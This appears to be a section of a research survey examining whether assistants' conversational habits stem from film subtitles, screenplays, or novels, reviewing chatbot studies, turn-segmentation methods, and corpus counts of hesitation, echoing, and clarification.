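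### Treating each line as a new speaker

Researchers who wanted to train chatbots on subtitles needed pairs of remarks and replies, and the easiest way to get them was to assume that the speaker changes with every sentence. Following an earlier chatbot paper, Hori and Hori (2017), in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6*, used this rule for an optional task in a dialogue system competition, treating any two consecutive sentences as a question and its answer. This gave them 31 million two-turn "dialogues" for training, averaging fewer than seven words per turn. No team submitted a system for the task, so the competition produced no evidence on how well the rule worked.

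The table applies the rule to the repair shop, with the silences taken from the subtitle file's times.

| Sentence | Silence before it | Actual speaker | Speaker if every sentence is a new turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you fix it? | – | Ruth | Customer |
| Probably. | 0.7 seconds | Daniel | Repairer |
| When did it stop? | 0.6 seconds | Daniel | Customer |
| Last night. | 0.5 seconds | Ruth | Repairer |
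| There was a pop. | Same block | Ruth | Customer |

Of the four neighbouring pairs, two are real exchanges. In one of the others Daniel answers himself, and in the other Ruth answers herself. Strict alternation also mixes up the roles, so the customer asks the repairer when the radio stopped. Someone studying how experts question the people they help would be misled by this version of the scene.

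Timing alone doesn't show where the speaker changes. The pause within Daniel's turn is longer than the one before Ruth's answer but shorter than the one before his turn begins, so no cut-off in pause length would separate changes of speaker from continuations.

### Cutting at long silences

Longer silences are more useful for finding where a conversation ends. In *Hierarchical Pre-training for Sequence Labelling in Spoken Dialog*, Chapuis, Colombo and colleagues (2020) assigned two consecutive utterances to the same conversation if less than six seconds of silence separated them. They dropped conversations that were too short for their model, which read five utterances at a time. They report 54,642,424 conversations from 446,520 "movies or series". The second number is so close to the number of subtitle files in the Pile that it is probably a count of files, including repeat uploads, rather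 than distinct titles.

Chapuis and colleagues' figures work out at about 122 conversations per file and 42 words per conversation. Xie and Pu (2021), in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, cut at gaps of more than five seconds and got nine million dialogues from 447,000 files, or about 20 per file. This is odd, because their shorter limit should have produced more dialogues per file. Perhaps Chapuis and colleagues divided long conversations into pieces short enough for their model to read, since 42 words is only five or six subtitle sentences. The count depends heavily on the procedure, and neither figure is a good estimate of how many conversations the films contain.

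The rule can also divide the dialogue wrongly. It splits one conversation in two if Daniel spends eight seconds unscrewing the back of the radio before he answers, and it may join two unrelated conversations if the film cuts from the shop to a shouting match in the street. Even when it divides the dialogue correctly, it doesn't identify who is speaking.

### Borrowing names from scripts

Many films and episodes with subtitles also have a script online that includes the speakers' names. Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, collected scripts for 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes and matched them to the subtitles sentence by sentence, using a method Lison and a colleague had published the year before. When a program finds "Probably. When did it stop?" under DANIEL in the screenplay, it can copy that name to both subtitle blocks and mark a change of speaker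 before the first and after the second. The match is seldom perfect for a whole film, because actors alter lines and editors cut scenes.

To get clean examples of one person replying to another, Lison and Bibauw kept only stretches of dialogue with two participants, since in a larger group it is hard to know who is answering whom. They then required a change of speaker between the remark and the reply, and removed pairs that mentioned characters' names or contained rare words. These filters left 95,624 pairs, about 0.1% of the examples in their subtitle corpus.

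So small a set was of limited use for training a chatbot directly. They used it instead to train a second model that scores how much any pair of lines resembles a real remark and reply. These scores became weights in the chatbot's training. If L is the chatbot's error on pair i and w is the weight of that pair, training minimises

total error = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ

A doubtful pair, such as Daniel answering himself, should get a low weight and have little effect.

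The improvement was small. The chatbot chose replies from a list, and Lison and Bibauw tested how often it ranked the true reply first among ten. Weighting raised this from 44% to 47% on film scripts and from 52% to 56% on stage plays. Human judges rated the replies at 3.04 out of 5 with weighting and 2.97 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. One example shows the fault they were trying to fix. After a general asks, "Do you recognize my voice?", the unweighted chatbot picks a line in which another general introduces himself, as if the first speaker were still talking. The weighted one picks a line that begins "Yes, sir."

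### How often a classifier is right

Files with borrowed speaker names can also be used to train a classifier that finds turn boundaries in all the other files by predicting whether the same person speaks two consecutive lines. The 2016 version used the wording, timing and appearance of the subtitles and was right 78% of the time. Human annotators also found the task difficult, which suggests that the text often doesn't show whether the speaker has changed.

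Xie and Pu built a classifier by the same procedure and reached 76.69%. That sounds respectable, but a dialogue needs a correct decision at every join. If the classifier is right with probability a at each join, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets a dialogue of n lines entirely right is

P = aⁿ⁻¹

For ten turns of one line each, the chance of correctly deciding whether the speaker changes between every pair of consecutive lines is 0.7669⁹, or about 9%. But ten turns usually take more than ten lines. Xie and Pu's turns average 16.6 tokens, a little over two subtitle sentences. At two lines per turn, there are 19 decisions, including those where the speaker does not change, and the chance falls to about 0.6%.

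Independence is only an approximation, because errors cluster. A quiet scene of questions and answers between two people may be easier throughout than a family argument or a file with bad timing. If the classifier is right 95% of the time in half of the dialogues and 58.4% of the time in the other half, its average is still 76.7%, but it gets all nine joins right in about 32% of dialogues, because most of the easy ones come out clean. The true figure could therefore be well above 9%, and the clean dialogues would over-represent orderly talk between two people. An assistant's conversations are also like this, so a data set that kept only clean dialogues would resemble a chat more than films do.

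Xie and Pu's chatbot treats each dialogue as two people taking turns. If the classifier misses one change of speaker, it can therefore also cause later errors, because everything after it goes to the wrong person until another error happens to swap them back. Even if the classifier found every change, that wouldn't be enough to tell whether the third turn in a scene with several people belongs to the first speaker or to someone new.

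Models trained on the Pile got the subtitles without any of these repairs. A large language model could still work out who is speaking more accurately than the classifier did. A person reading "Did he say sub?" after "Our sub" knows at once that someone else is speaking, and a model with a good grasp of dialogue can presumably infer the same. It would have to do so without the subtitle times, which both classifiers had.

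### Text that names its speakers

Screenplays and interview transcripts name the speaker, so researchers don't have to infer who is talking, and a screenplay's headings also mark the start of each scene. MediaSum, a dataset of roughly 460,000 interview transcripts from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, names the speaker of each turn, often with a role such as host. A researcher can use such text to gather everything one presenter said over many programmes and check whether her manner stays the same.

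Plain text can identify speakers, as the Pile's labelled sources show. The European Parliament's records came with a tag giving each speaker's number, language and name, which Gao and colleagues reduced to the name alone, such as "Pronk". Their chat logs put a nickname before each message. One of their two samples of YouTube captions, from a news report, names the correspondent when he begins to speak. The film subtitles have no names because the uploaded files rarely had any.

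### What each kind of text can teach

A model can learn from unlabelled subtitles that "When did it stop?" calls for a time, but they are poor evidence of when a speaker should stop, because a reply looks the same as a continuation by the same speaker. Screenplays and transcripts also mark where the speaker changes, so they are more likely to be the source of any turn-taking a model learns in pretraining.

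The roles of helper and helped are harder to identify from subtitles than from a screenplay, which may label the turns DOCTOR and PATIENT. Subtitle dialogue often reveals these roles, as when someone says "Yes, doctor", but the model has to keep track of which person is the doctor.

Subtitles are weakest as evidence of character and voice. To learn that Daniel is gruff but helpful, a model has to connect his lines across the whole film, and nothing in the text connects them. Attempts to repair the data make this worse. Xie and Pu's cleaned dialogues average fewer than five turns, and Chapuis and colleagues' conversations average 42 words, so the data sets with the best evidence about replies contain very little about any one person. A novel, by contrast, keeps naming its characters for hundreds of pages. If assistants learned from fiction how to maintain a consistent character, novels and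 screenplays are both more likely sources than subtitles.

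## What chatbots trained mainly on subtitles and scripts learned

If script-like text gives a model a persona, a chatbot trained on little else should have one. Researchers built many such chatbots in the 2010s. *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (Csáky, 2019) notes that chatbots for open-ended conversation usually learned from film scripts or from posts and replies like those on Twitter.

Most of these old chatbots had no initial training on a huge general corpus, no post-training and no ability to take in a long conversation at once, all of which a current assistant's model has. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what scripts contribute to a current model, but they do show what this kind of text teaches a model trained on little else. The old research also includes a direct comparison of dialogue from films with dialogue from novels.

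### A subtitle chatbot and a helpdesk chatbot

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network on 62 million sentences (923 million tokens) from OpenSubtitles. They assumed that the speaker changed with every sentence, and trained the network to predict each sentence from the one before it. One half of the network condensed a remark into a list of numbers, and the other half used those numbers to write a reply one word at a time. According to *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (2019), most later research on chatbots that write their own replies built on this design.

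The network reached a perplexity of 17 on unseen subtitles, compared with 28 for an older method based on counting short word sequences. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's next-word predictions are. A perplexity of 17 means they are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely words.

When asked about itself, the chatbot said it was a woman named Julia, born on 20 July 1977, who lived "out in the boonies". These answers sound like a persona, but the chatbot also told a user that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le attribute such contradictions to the simplicity of their model and data, and list the lack of a coherent personality among the chatbot's main limitations.

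The subtitle chatbot often sounded like a bad-tempered film character. When a user kept asking it to define morality, it replied "i'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!", then "you're not a cop", and finally "be a man!" People still preferred it to CleverBot, a popular chatbot of the time. Four judges compared the two on 200 questions, and at least three judges chose the subtitle chatbot on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60.

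The contradictions are weaker evidence against scripts than they seem, because a network trained only on neighbouring sentences cannot learn that the lawyer in the first scene is still a lawyer in the tenth. A complete subtitle file contains some clues to that, but this training did not use them.

Vinyals and Le trained a second chatbot on 30 million tokens of chats between customers and an IT helpdesk, with markers for turns and speakers. Its manner was recognisably an assistant's. It asked which operating system the customer used and what the error message was, suggested a step to try, asked whether it could help with anything else, and wished the customer a nice night. But it also made mistakes, such as asking a Linux user which version of Windows was on the machine.

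The helpdesk network was smaller than the subtitle network, learned from about a thirtieth as much text, and covered a much narrower subject, so the two allow only a rough comparison. Still, the helpdesk network probably provides the period's most useful result on claim (b), about where the roles of helper and helped come from. It learned the helper's role from records of people helping, rather than from film scripts or prose fiction.

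### Why the replies were bland

Chatbots of this generation were notorious for replies such as "I don't know". In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) attribute the problem to choosing the most likely reply, which is in effect the consensus of everyone in the training data. They give the example of "Are you pregnant?", to which "I'm not pregnant" is a good consensus answer.

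The same mechanism can produce contradictions. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that a model choosing replies by likelihood has no way to keep one speaker's answers consistent. The most common answers to "Where do you live now?" and "In which city do you live now?" may come from different groups of people.

One remedy was to ask how well a reply predicts the message it answers. With M for the message, R for the reply and |R| for its length, Li and colleagues ranked candidate replies by a score that, leaving out the speaker, is

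score = log p(R | M) + λ · log p(M | R) + γ · |R|

Suppose that Daniel asks when the radio stopped. A model gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and "Last night" 1%, so the bland reply wins on likelihood alone. But "I don't know" could follow almost any question, so it might predict Daniel's exact question with a probability of only 0.00001, against 0.001 for "Last night". With λ at 0.5 and no adjustment for length, the scores are −8.75 and −8.06, and "Last night" wins. (The probabilities are invented.)

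In *The Gutenberg Dialogue Dataset*, Csaky and Recski (2020) argue instead that chatbots trained on OpenSubtitles give generic replies because the dataset doesn't mark where turns and conversations begin and end. They cite a chatbot that answered "sure" when given a remark about green, black and scented teas with the question "any others?"

Missing turn boundaries may make replies blander, but they can't be the whole cause. Li and colleagues' ordinary Twitter chatbot, trained on posts and replies with clear boundaries, answered a question about its employer with "I work for a company." Csáky trained chatbots on film dialogue with marked turns, and they too usually gave very generic answers until he let them start to memorise the training data. The blandness of these systems therefore came more from how they learned and chose replies than from films.

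### A vector for each speaker

Researchers were learning character models from films before these neural chatbots existed. In 2011, Grace Lin and Marilyn Walker published a study of character models learned from film, and in 2012 Walker, Lin and Jennifer Sawyer published an annotated corpus of film dialogue for studying character style. Li and colleagues describe such work as generalising a character's style through statistical analysis.

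Li and colleagues instead let the network learn the characters for itself. They gave each speaker a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. If v is the speaker's embedding, w the latest word and h the network's running summary of the reply, each step computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, w_t, v)

The embedding therefore influences every word of the reply. Whenever the network predicts a speaker's words badly, training adjusts the embedding along with the rest of the network. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) compares this to word embeddings. Words with similar uses end up with similar numbers, and so do speakers who give similar replies. If one British-sounding user has said that she lives in the UK, the network can predict the same answer for another who has never said where they live.

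A second version combined the speaker's embedding with the addressee's, because people talk differently to different people. Li and colleagues tested both versions on scripts of the American comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, which had 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. That was too little text to teach a network to converse, so they trained it on OpenSubtitles first and then on the scripts.

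| Measure | No speaker information | Speaker | Speaker and addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| BLEU (higher is better) | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |

BLEU measures how closely a reply's words and phrases match those of the real one. Giving the model the speaker's identity improved results slightly on both measures, and adding the addressee's identity made almost no further difference. Li and colleagues call their gains "not spectacular".

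Li and colleagues tested consistency with Twitter data, not the scripts. They trained speaker embeddings for 74,003 Twitter users, who averaged about 92 turns each. They then wrote 24 pairs of questions that a coherent person should answer compatibly, such as which country and which city the person lives in, and put them to randomly chosen personas. Judges compared the answers with those of a chatbot without speaker embeddings and, leaving out ties, found the version with embeddings more consistent in 56.7% of cases. It won clearly in 6.1% of cases, and the version without embeddings did so in 1.6%. One simulated user answered that it lived in Jakarta and in Indonesia, but came from England.

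The only evidence of what the network learned from television scripts is a set of sample replies, and they are not impressive. Li and colleagues asked it "Do you love me?" with eight pairings of speaker and addressee, and all eight replies began "Of course". Sheldon, the socially awkward physicist of *The Big Bang Theory*, gave Emily and Penny exactly the same answer. The network had learned to use the addressee's name more reliably than to reflect the speaker's character. One reply, from Rachel, included the stage direction "(kisses him)", which almost certainly came from the scripts. So a small amount of script, added after a great deal of subtitle text, visibly affected the replies.

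*Hi Sheldon! Creating Deep Personalized Characters from TV Shows* (2023) fairly criticizes this line of work for mainly keeping a chatbot's personal information consistent, rather than its character. A chatbot that always names the same home town may still be patient in one reply and cruel in the next.

Csáky tried labels on a wider range of films. He used a corpus of 220,579 exchanges between 10,292 pairs of characters, and in one version added markers for the speaker and the addressee to each remark that the model had to answer. With the markers, perplexity improved from 17 to 15.4, but BLEU fell from 4.7 to 4.2. When asked its name, the version without markers replied "my name is sir robin of camelot!", a line from a Monty Python film. Csáky had by then trained it long enough to memorise some of its data, and it repeated the line without taking on the character's persona.

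### Dialogue from novels compared with dialogue from films

Csaky and Recski (the same Csáky) carried out the closest thing to a test of scripts against prose. They started from about 47,300 English books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works, and extracted the conversations in several steps:

1. They dropped 2,090 books with unusual, mostly archaic vocabulary.
2. They dropped 20,500 books with fewer than 150 quotation marks per 10,000 words, on the grounds that such books contain little dialogue.
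3. They kept the quoted speech, treated each paragraph as a new turn, and started a new dialogue wherever more than 150 characters of narration separated two quotations.
4. They removed turns of more than 100 words and dialogues with many rare words.

The procedure produced 14.8 million turns in 2.5 million dialogues, averaging 22 words per turn. It would get all three turns right in the novelist's version of the repair shop, because each is in its own paragraph and the narration between them is short. It would also delete Ruth's expectation that Daniel would say no.

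Csaky and Recski checked 100 pairs of neighbouring turns by hand and found no error in 89. Errors were more common in whole dialogues, and only 16 of 50 had none. The most common error, found in 17 dialogues, was that a long stretch of narration had split one conversation in two. In seven dialogues, the same person had two turns in a row.

They then trained chatbots on equal amounts of dialogue from the novels and from OpenSubtitles. Some were small networks trained from scratch, using the Transformer design of current language models. The others started from GPT-2, an OpenAI model pretrained on web text. They tested the chatbots on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations for learners of English, and PersonaChat, a collection of small talk written by paid participants. They ran each test before and after further training on dialogues from the collection used for that test. The table gives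 the figure for novels first, then the figure for subtitles.

| Test | Model | Further training | Words per reply | Coherence | Different words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | From scratch | No | 7.5 / 4.8 | 0.579 / 0.458 | 2.51 / 0.09 |
| DailyDialog | From scratch | Yes | 8.7 / 8.8 | 0.580 / 0.482 | 2.92 / 0.20 |
| DailyDialog | GPT-2 | No | 9.1 / 5.7 | 0.559 / 0.532 | 3.33 / 4.63 |
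| DailyDialog | GPT-2 | Yes | 9.6 / 9.4 | 0.573 / 0.574 | 4.07 / 4.55 |
| PersonaChat | From scratch | No | 8.3 / 6.6 | 0.574 / 0.476 | 1.54 / 0.04 |
| PersonaChat | From scratch | Yes | 11.0 / 10.6 | 0.593 / 0.444 | 1.04 / 0.11 |
| PersonaChat | GPT-2 | No | 9.5 / 6.0 | 0.551 / 0.537 | 2.06 / 2.94 |
| PersonaChat | GPT-2 | Yes | 11.0 / 10.5 | 0.590 / 0.583 | 1.82 / 2.05 |

Coherence measures how close a reply is in meaning to the remark it answers. The last column shows the number of different words in all of a chatbot's replies as a share of the total words it wrote, so a low figure means the chatbot kept repeating itself.

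Among the networks trained from scratch, those trained on novels did much better than those trained on subtitles. The subtitle version used so few different words that it must have given much the same answer to nearly everything. With GPT-2, the novel version's advantage was smaller, and the subtitle version's replies were more varied, though partly because they were shorter and left less room for repetition. After further training on DailyDialog, the novel version scored 0.573 for coherence and the subtitle version 0.574. A GPT-2 chatbot trained on neither collection scored 0.576.

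GPT-2 resembles current base models more than the small networks do, so its results are the better guide to current models. They suggest that general pretraining followed by training on the target kind of conversation can remove most of the difference between the two sources, at least on these measures.

The measures are unreliable. On DailyDialog, before further training, GPT-2 trained on novels had a BLEU score (counting words and word pairs) of 0.109, and GPT-2 trained on subtitles had 0.079, but replies picked at random from DailyDialog's training data scored 0.117. Csaky and Recski question the value of BLEU in this setting for much the same reason. They didn't ask people to rate the replies, and they left evaluation of whole dialogues for later work. In smaller comparisons in seven languages, including English, novels did better than subtitles on more of the measures in every language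 except Hungarian.

The result also doesn't show that prose fiction is better training data. The dialogue from novels had fairly reliable turn boundaries, while every subtitle line counted as a new turn even when the speaker hadn't changed, so cleaner boundaries could account for the whole advantage. The extraction kept only the dialogue from the novels, so the experiment couldn't test whether narration about characters' motives helps.

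Training on novels gave chatbots no more of a stable self than training on films did. Csaky and Recski print five randomly chosen test messages with the replies. The GPT-2 chatbot trained on novels answered a message from someone from Germany with "i'm a british spy", and after further training on PersonaChat it replied that it came from Baltimore and also from Florida. One of its replies before the further training, "very well. it's a bargain", sounds like the nineteenth century, but none of its five replies afterwards has that tone. Five examples can't establish much, but they are consistent with the source shaping the voice until later training replaces it.

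### Learning where the speaker changes

Claim (a), about turn-taking, predicts that a model should benefit from text that shows who is speaking. Cho, Song and colleagues (2024), in *SPECTRUM*, tested something close to this, though their models summarised long meetings instead of chatting. In a first stage, the models learned from subtitles and the Gutenberg dialogues without any turn labels. In a second, they learned from interview transcripts, YouTube news and talk shows, film quotations and machine-written dialogues, all with the turns marked. During the second stage the model had to reconstruct missing sentences and also predict, for each sentence, whether the speaker had changed:

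total error = L_gen + β · L_turn

L_gen is the error on the missing sentences, L_turn is the error on changes of speaker, and β sets the weight of the second task. In a trial on QMSum, a collection of meetings, adding the turn task raised the summary score, which measures overlap with summaries written by people, from 16.16 to 16.36. Training on the unlabelled text without the turn task gave 16.28. The gain of 0.2 is too small to be strong evidence that the turn task helps.

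The full experiments, which used a different model, suggest something similar. The score on QMSum was 19.02 before any of this training, 21.26 after the unlabelled stage alone, and 21.84 after the best combination of both stages. On ICSI, a much smaller collection of meetings, the best combination raised the score from 22.83 to 24.31, but another mixture of the same data lowered it to 22.07. About nine-tenths of the words in the unlabelled stage came from subtitles. A model can evidently learn a good deal about following a conversation from unlabelled subtitles, at least if it has already had general pretraining, as these models had.

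### Hostility and tone

Film characters use insults and threats far more than assistants do, so it matters how much of this language is in the data. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran automatic detectors over four dialogue collections. These included the Cornell Movie Dialogue Corpus, the collection of film exchanges that Csáky used, but not OpenSubtitles.

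| Collection | Offensive language | Hate speech | Bias (0 to 3) | Sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell film dialogue | 2.28% | 0.66% | 0.162 | 0.087 |
| Twitter | 3.63% | 0.63% | 0.155 | 0.400 |
| Reddit politics | 4.50% | 2.38% | 0.146 | −0.178 |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.068 | 0.291 |

The detectors make mistakes. One classed "killing a process", an ordinary computing phrase, as discriminatory, and Henderson and colleagues had to correct for it. Still, by this measure, film dialogue contains roughly as much hate speech as Twitter, and its average sentiment is close to neutral. The technical support chats are much less offensive and rather more positive. If an assistant's politeness reflects the average tone of one of these sources, that source is more likely to be technical support than film.

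Henderson and colleagues also trained chatbots on the Twitter data. When one of them searched for the most likely replies, 0.21% contained offensive language. When the same chatbot picked its words at random according to their probabilities, 4.06% did, slightly more than in the Twitter data. Searching for the most likely replies had hidden most of the offensive language the network had learned, so inoffensive replies are poor evidence that a model's training data contained little offensive language.

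Tone was also easy to change on purpose. Colombo, Witon and colleagues (2019), in *Affect-Driven Dialog Generation*, trained chatbots on film dialogue and let the user choose an emotion for the reply. In response to "Be careful, I have a knife", the chatbot set to anger replied "I'm going to kill you", and the one set to joy replied "I'm going to marry you." Because films contain dialogue in every tone, claim (c), about character and voice, still needs another explanation for why the Assistant uses one tone so consistently.

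### What carries over to current assistants

The old results suggest that speaker labels help a little. A chatbot given the identity of the speaker it was imitating gave somewhat more consistent answers, although the judges' evidence comes from Twitter accounts, not scripts. Training on unlabelled subtitles did produce a chatbot without a stable self, but the problem isn't specific to subtitles. Li and colleagues' ordinary Twitter chatbot gave its home as Los Angeles, Madrid and England within three questions.

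The amount of text under a single speaker label may matter more than whether the text is a script. In Csáky's film corpus, a pair of characters has about 21 exchanges on average. The 13 television characters had more than 5,000 turns each, but the model's imitation of Sheldon still didn't sound like him. The Assistant's marker in a chat template works much like a speaker embedding, and a developer can put as many example conversations behind it as it can afford, giving the Assistant far more lines than any sitcom character. If so, post-training could give the Assistant a stable self whatever mixture of scripts and novels the model was trained on before.

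## Choosing habits that could reveal the source

When Daniel asks Ruth when her radio stopped, he does what repairers do in films, in novels, in recorded interviews and on advice forums. An assistant could have learned to ask this from any of them. A habit is evidence for scripts only if it is common in scripts and rare in other text, so the search for useful habits has to start with counts. Linguists have made many such counts for film and television to find out whether screen dialogue could stand in for real conversation in research and language teaching.

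### Screen dialogue and recorded conversation

Scripted dialogue closely resembles real conversation. Quaglio's *Television dialogue and natural conversation* (2008) compared transcripts of *Friends* with recorded American conversation and concluded that the sitcom shares the core linguistic features of face-to-face talk. His book *Television Dialogue* (2009) compares the two on close to 100 features. Levshina's *Online film subtitles as a corpus* (2017) measured how closely word frequencies in the subtitles of 57 films matched those in other kinds of English. For films made in English, the correlation was 0.95 with British conversation and 0.93 with American conversation. It was 0.82 with American fiction, 0.70 with British fiction, and lower still with newspapers. So no one can tell from an assistant's informal vocabulary whether it learned from films or from recordings of real people.

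The differences lie in particular words. The table turns some of Levshina's counts into rates per 100,000 tokens.

| Word or phrase | Subtitles | Recorded conversation |
|---|---|---|
| er | 1 | 377 |
| erm | 0 | 239 |
| mm | 7 | 405 |
| sir | 79 | 6 |
| kill | 51 | 6 |
| crazy | 26 | 2 |
| I'm sorry | 42 | 8 |
| let's go | 47 | 3 |

Subtitles differ most sharply from real conversation in how little hesitation they contain. Subtitlers cause some of this gap by shortening what people say to fit the screen. Levshina mentions a Woody Allen film whose Spanish subtitles lost as much as 40% of the speech. But studies of transcribed television dialogue, which doesn't have to fit a limited space, also find fewer hesitation markers than in real conversation, so screenwriters must be leaving many of them out.

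Subtitles also contain fewer vague expressions, such as "a bit of", "stuff" and "probably", than ordinary conversation. Levshina suggests this is because film viewers only overhear the conversation and can't ask what a character means. This matters for claim (c), about character and voice, because "might", "probably" and "I suppose" also express doubt. An assistant that hedges a lot is using words that film characters use less than ordinary people do.

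Film dialogue has more greetings, polite formulas, commands and emotional words than real conversation. Real speakers spend more time on past events and absent people, which a film can show. The difference in greetings may depend on which conversations were recorded, however. Levshina points out that the people in her recordings mostly knew each other well and did not come and go, whereas film characters often arrive somewhere. A collection of first meetings between strangers might contain as many greetings as a film.

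### The missing counts for novels

These findings distinguish scripted talk from spontaneous talk, but the claim is about how scripts differ from prose fiction. Testing it would require counts of hesitation, vagueness and greetings in the quoted speech of novels, compared with the same counts for films. Those figures appear to be missing. Levshina's fiction samples are whole texts, so the correlations above compare film dialogue with a mixture of dialogue and narration.

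Novels and films may leave out the same features of everyday speech. Lancaster University's *Handout 12 Spoken language vs fiction* (2020) groups novels with drama, television, film and radio as writing that has to do several jobs at once. It quotes the linguist Monika Bednarek, who explains that television dialogue avoids vague language to stay comprehensible, and avoids repetition and long monologues to stay entertaining. Novelists have similar reasons to leave out a character's "erm". If they do, an assistant's lack of hesitation is no evidence of which kind of fiction it learned from.

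Turns in the Gutenberg dialogues, which come from novels, averaged 22 words, not counting the very long ones that Csaky and Recski left out. That is a little longer than the turns in subtitles or telephone calls, but much shorter than an assistant's answer.

### Models that imitate a telephone call

Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, had four language models write telephone conversations between strangers. They matched the topics and the speakers' ages, genders and education to 200 real calls from Switchboard, an American collection. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote one turn at a time, while two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, wrote each conversation all at once.

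In the main part of the call, people averaged 14 words a turn. GPT-4 averaged 53 to 56, depending on the instructions, and Claude 78 to 84. Vicuna averaged 17 and Wayfarer 19. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that a model can write turns of a natural length when it composes a whole scene, as a screenwriter does, and that long turns are part of how the Assistant answers.

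People said "uh-huh" about once every 100 words. GPT-4 and Claude almost never did unless they were instructed to use such words. When instructed, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh", far more often than people would on the telephone. GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely" when it had only the basic instructions. Mayor and colleagues think the models' pretraining text probably contains a lot of fictional dialogue, where such signals of listening are scarce. This is close to the claim about scripts, but "fictional dialogue" covers novels as well as films. They also suggest that the excessive agreement may have causes unrelated to a shortage of recorded speech.

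The study also shows why counting is better than relying on impressions. Mayor and colleagues gave people four-turn extracts and asked whether humans or machines had produced them. People judged the openings of real calls to be human in only 14 of 49 cases, evidently because the calls didn't fit their firm idea of how a telephone call begins. Someone who feels that an assistant "talks like a film" may be making a similar mistake.

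### Asking, checking and over-answering

People in conversation check that they have understood each other, a process linguists call grounding. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label acts of grounding both in conversations with OpenAI's models and in typed conversations where one person played the assistant.

| Share of turns | Models | People playing the assistant |
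|---|---|---|
| Asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

The paper's best-known result is that models are three times less likely than people to clarify. That compares models with their own users, who clarified in 6% of turns. People in the assistant's role clarified as rarely as the models did, so a low rate of clarifying questions may come with the job. (The two sets of conversations involved different requests, which limits the comparison.)

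The larger contrasts are in follow-up questions and over-answering. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, compared with a ratio of 1.7 where both parties were human. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that models tend to proceed as if both sides already understood each other. Daniel needs one short question to find out when the radio stopped, while a model in Shaikh and colleagues' data would be more likely to explain every common cause of a silent radio.

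Clarifying questions would be poor evidence that a persona came from scripts, even if assistants asked more of them, because doctors, detectives and shopkeepers ask them in every kind of text.

Whether an assistant interrupts also reveals nothing about its training data, because the chat software makes it wait for the user to finish. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) notes that people, unlike models, interrupt and murmur "mm-hmm" while someone else is talking.

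### Echoing the other speaker

People tend to take up each other's small words without noticing. If Ruth's remark contains a negation, Daniel's reply is a little more likely to contain one. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, looked for this effect in scripts from 617 films. For any class of words, they measured

echo = P(reply contains the class | remark contains it) − P(reply contains the class)

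Suppose Daniel uses a negation in 30% of all his replies to Ruth, and in 40% of his replies to remarks that contain one. His echo for negations is then 0.10.

Film characters echoed each other's use of all nine word classes tested, which included articles, prepositions and pronouns. The effect weakened when the researchers compared a remark with a later reply instead of the next one, so a shared topic can't explain all of it. The screenwriters had reproduced a habit of real speech that few of them know about, but in every class their characters echoed each other less than Twitter users did.

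Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied a version of this measure to conversations with ChatGPT from when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In English, ChatGPT's average echo across the classes of small words was 0.068, and its users' was 0.035. Users echoed ChatGPT about as much as people echoed each other in a set of everyday dialogues (0.036), and somewhat more than people did in technical support chats (about 0.02). For negations, ChatGPT's echo was 0.213, while the echo between people was indistinguishable from zero. The gap between ChatGPT and its users appeared in all eight languages tested.

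The gap was wider for common nouns, at 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. Part of this may come from length, because a long answer about someone's code has many chances to repeat the word "code".

If assistants had learned from films how closely to follow another speaker's wording, they should echo less than people do, but ChatGPT echoed more. This counts against film scripts as the source, at least as the only one. It doesn't favour novels either, because there is no comparable figure for them. Post-training could easily have encouraged a model to repeat the user's words, and Blevins did not try to separate its effects from those of pretraining.

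### The habits side by side

Rates in the table are per 100,000 tokens, and a dash means that no suitable measurement has been found. The screenplay column relies partly on transcripts of television episodes.

| Habit | Screenplay | Subtitles | Unscripted transcript | Prose fiction | Written questions and answers | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation ("er", "erm") | Rare | 1 | 616 | – | – | – |
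| Interruption | – | – | Common | – | Impossible | Impossible |
| Vague wording | Less than in talk | Less than in talk | Common | – | – | – |
| Greetings and polite formulas | More than in talk | More than in talk | Fewer | – | – | – |
| Emotional words | More than in talk | More than in talk | Fewer | – | – | – |
| Average turn | – | About 17 tokens | 14 words | 22 words | – | 1,008 words |
| Echo of small words | Less than on Twitter | – | – | – | About 0.02 (support chat) | 0.068 |
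| Clarification | – | – | 2% of turns (typed) | – | – | 2% of turns |

The two columns that matter most for ruling out rival sources, prose fiction and written questions and answers, are almost empty. The assistants' column is out of date because most of its figures describe models that developers have since replaced several times. A researcher could fill these gaps without much difficulty by running Levshina's counts on the quoted speech in the Gutenberg dialogues, a sample of Stack Exchange answers and a current assistant's replies.

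Hesitation and vagueness can currently distinguish recorded talk from screen dialogue, as can greetings and emotional words if the situations are comparable. None of these habits has yet distinguished screen dialogue from novels.

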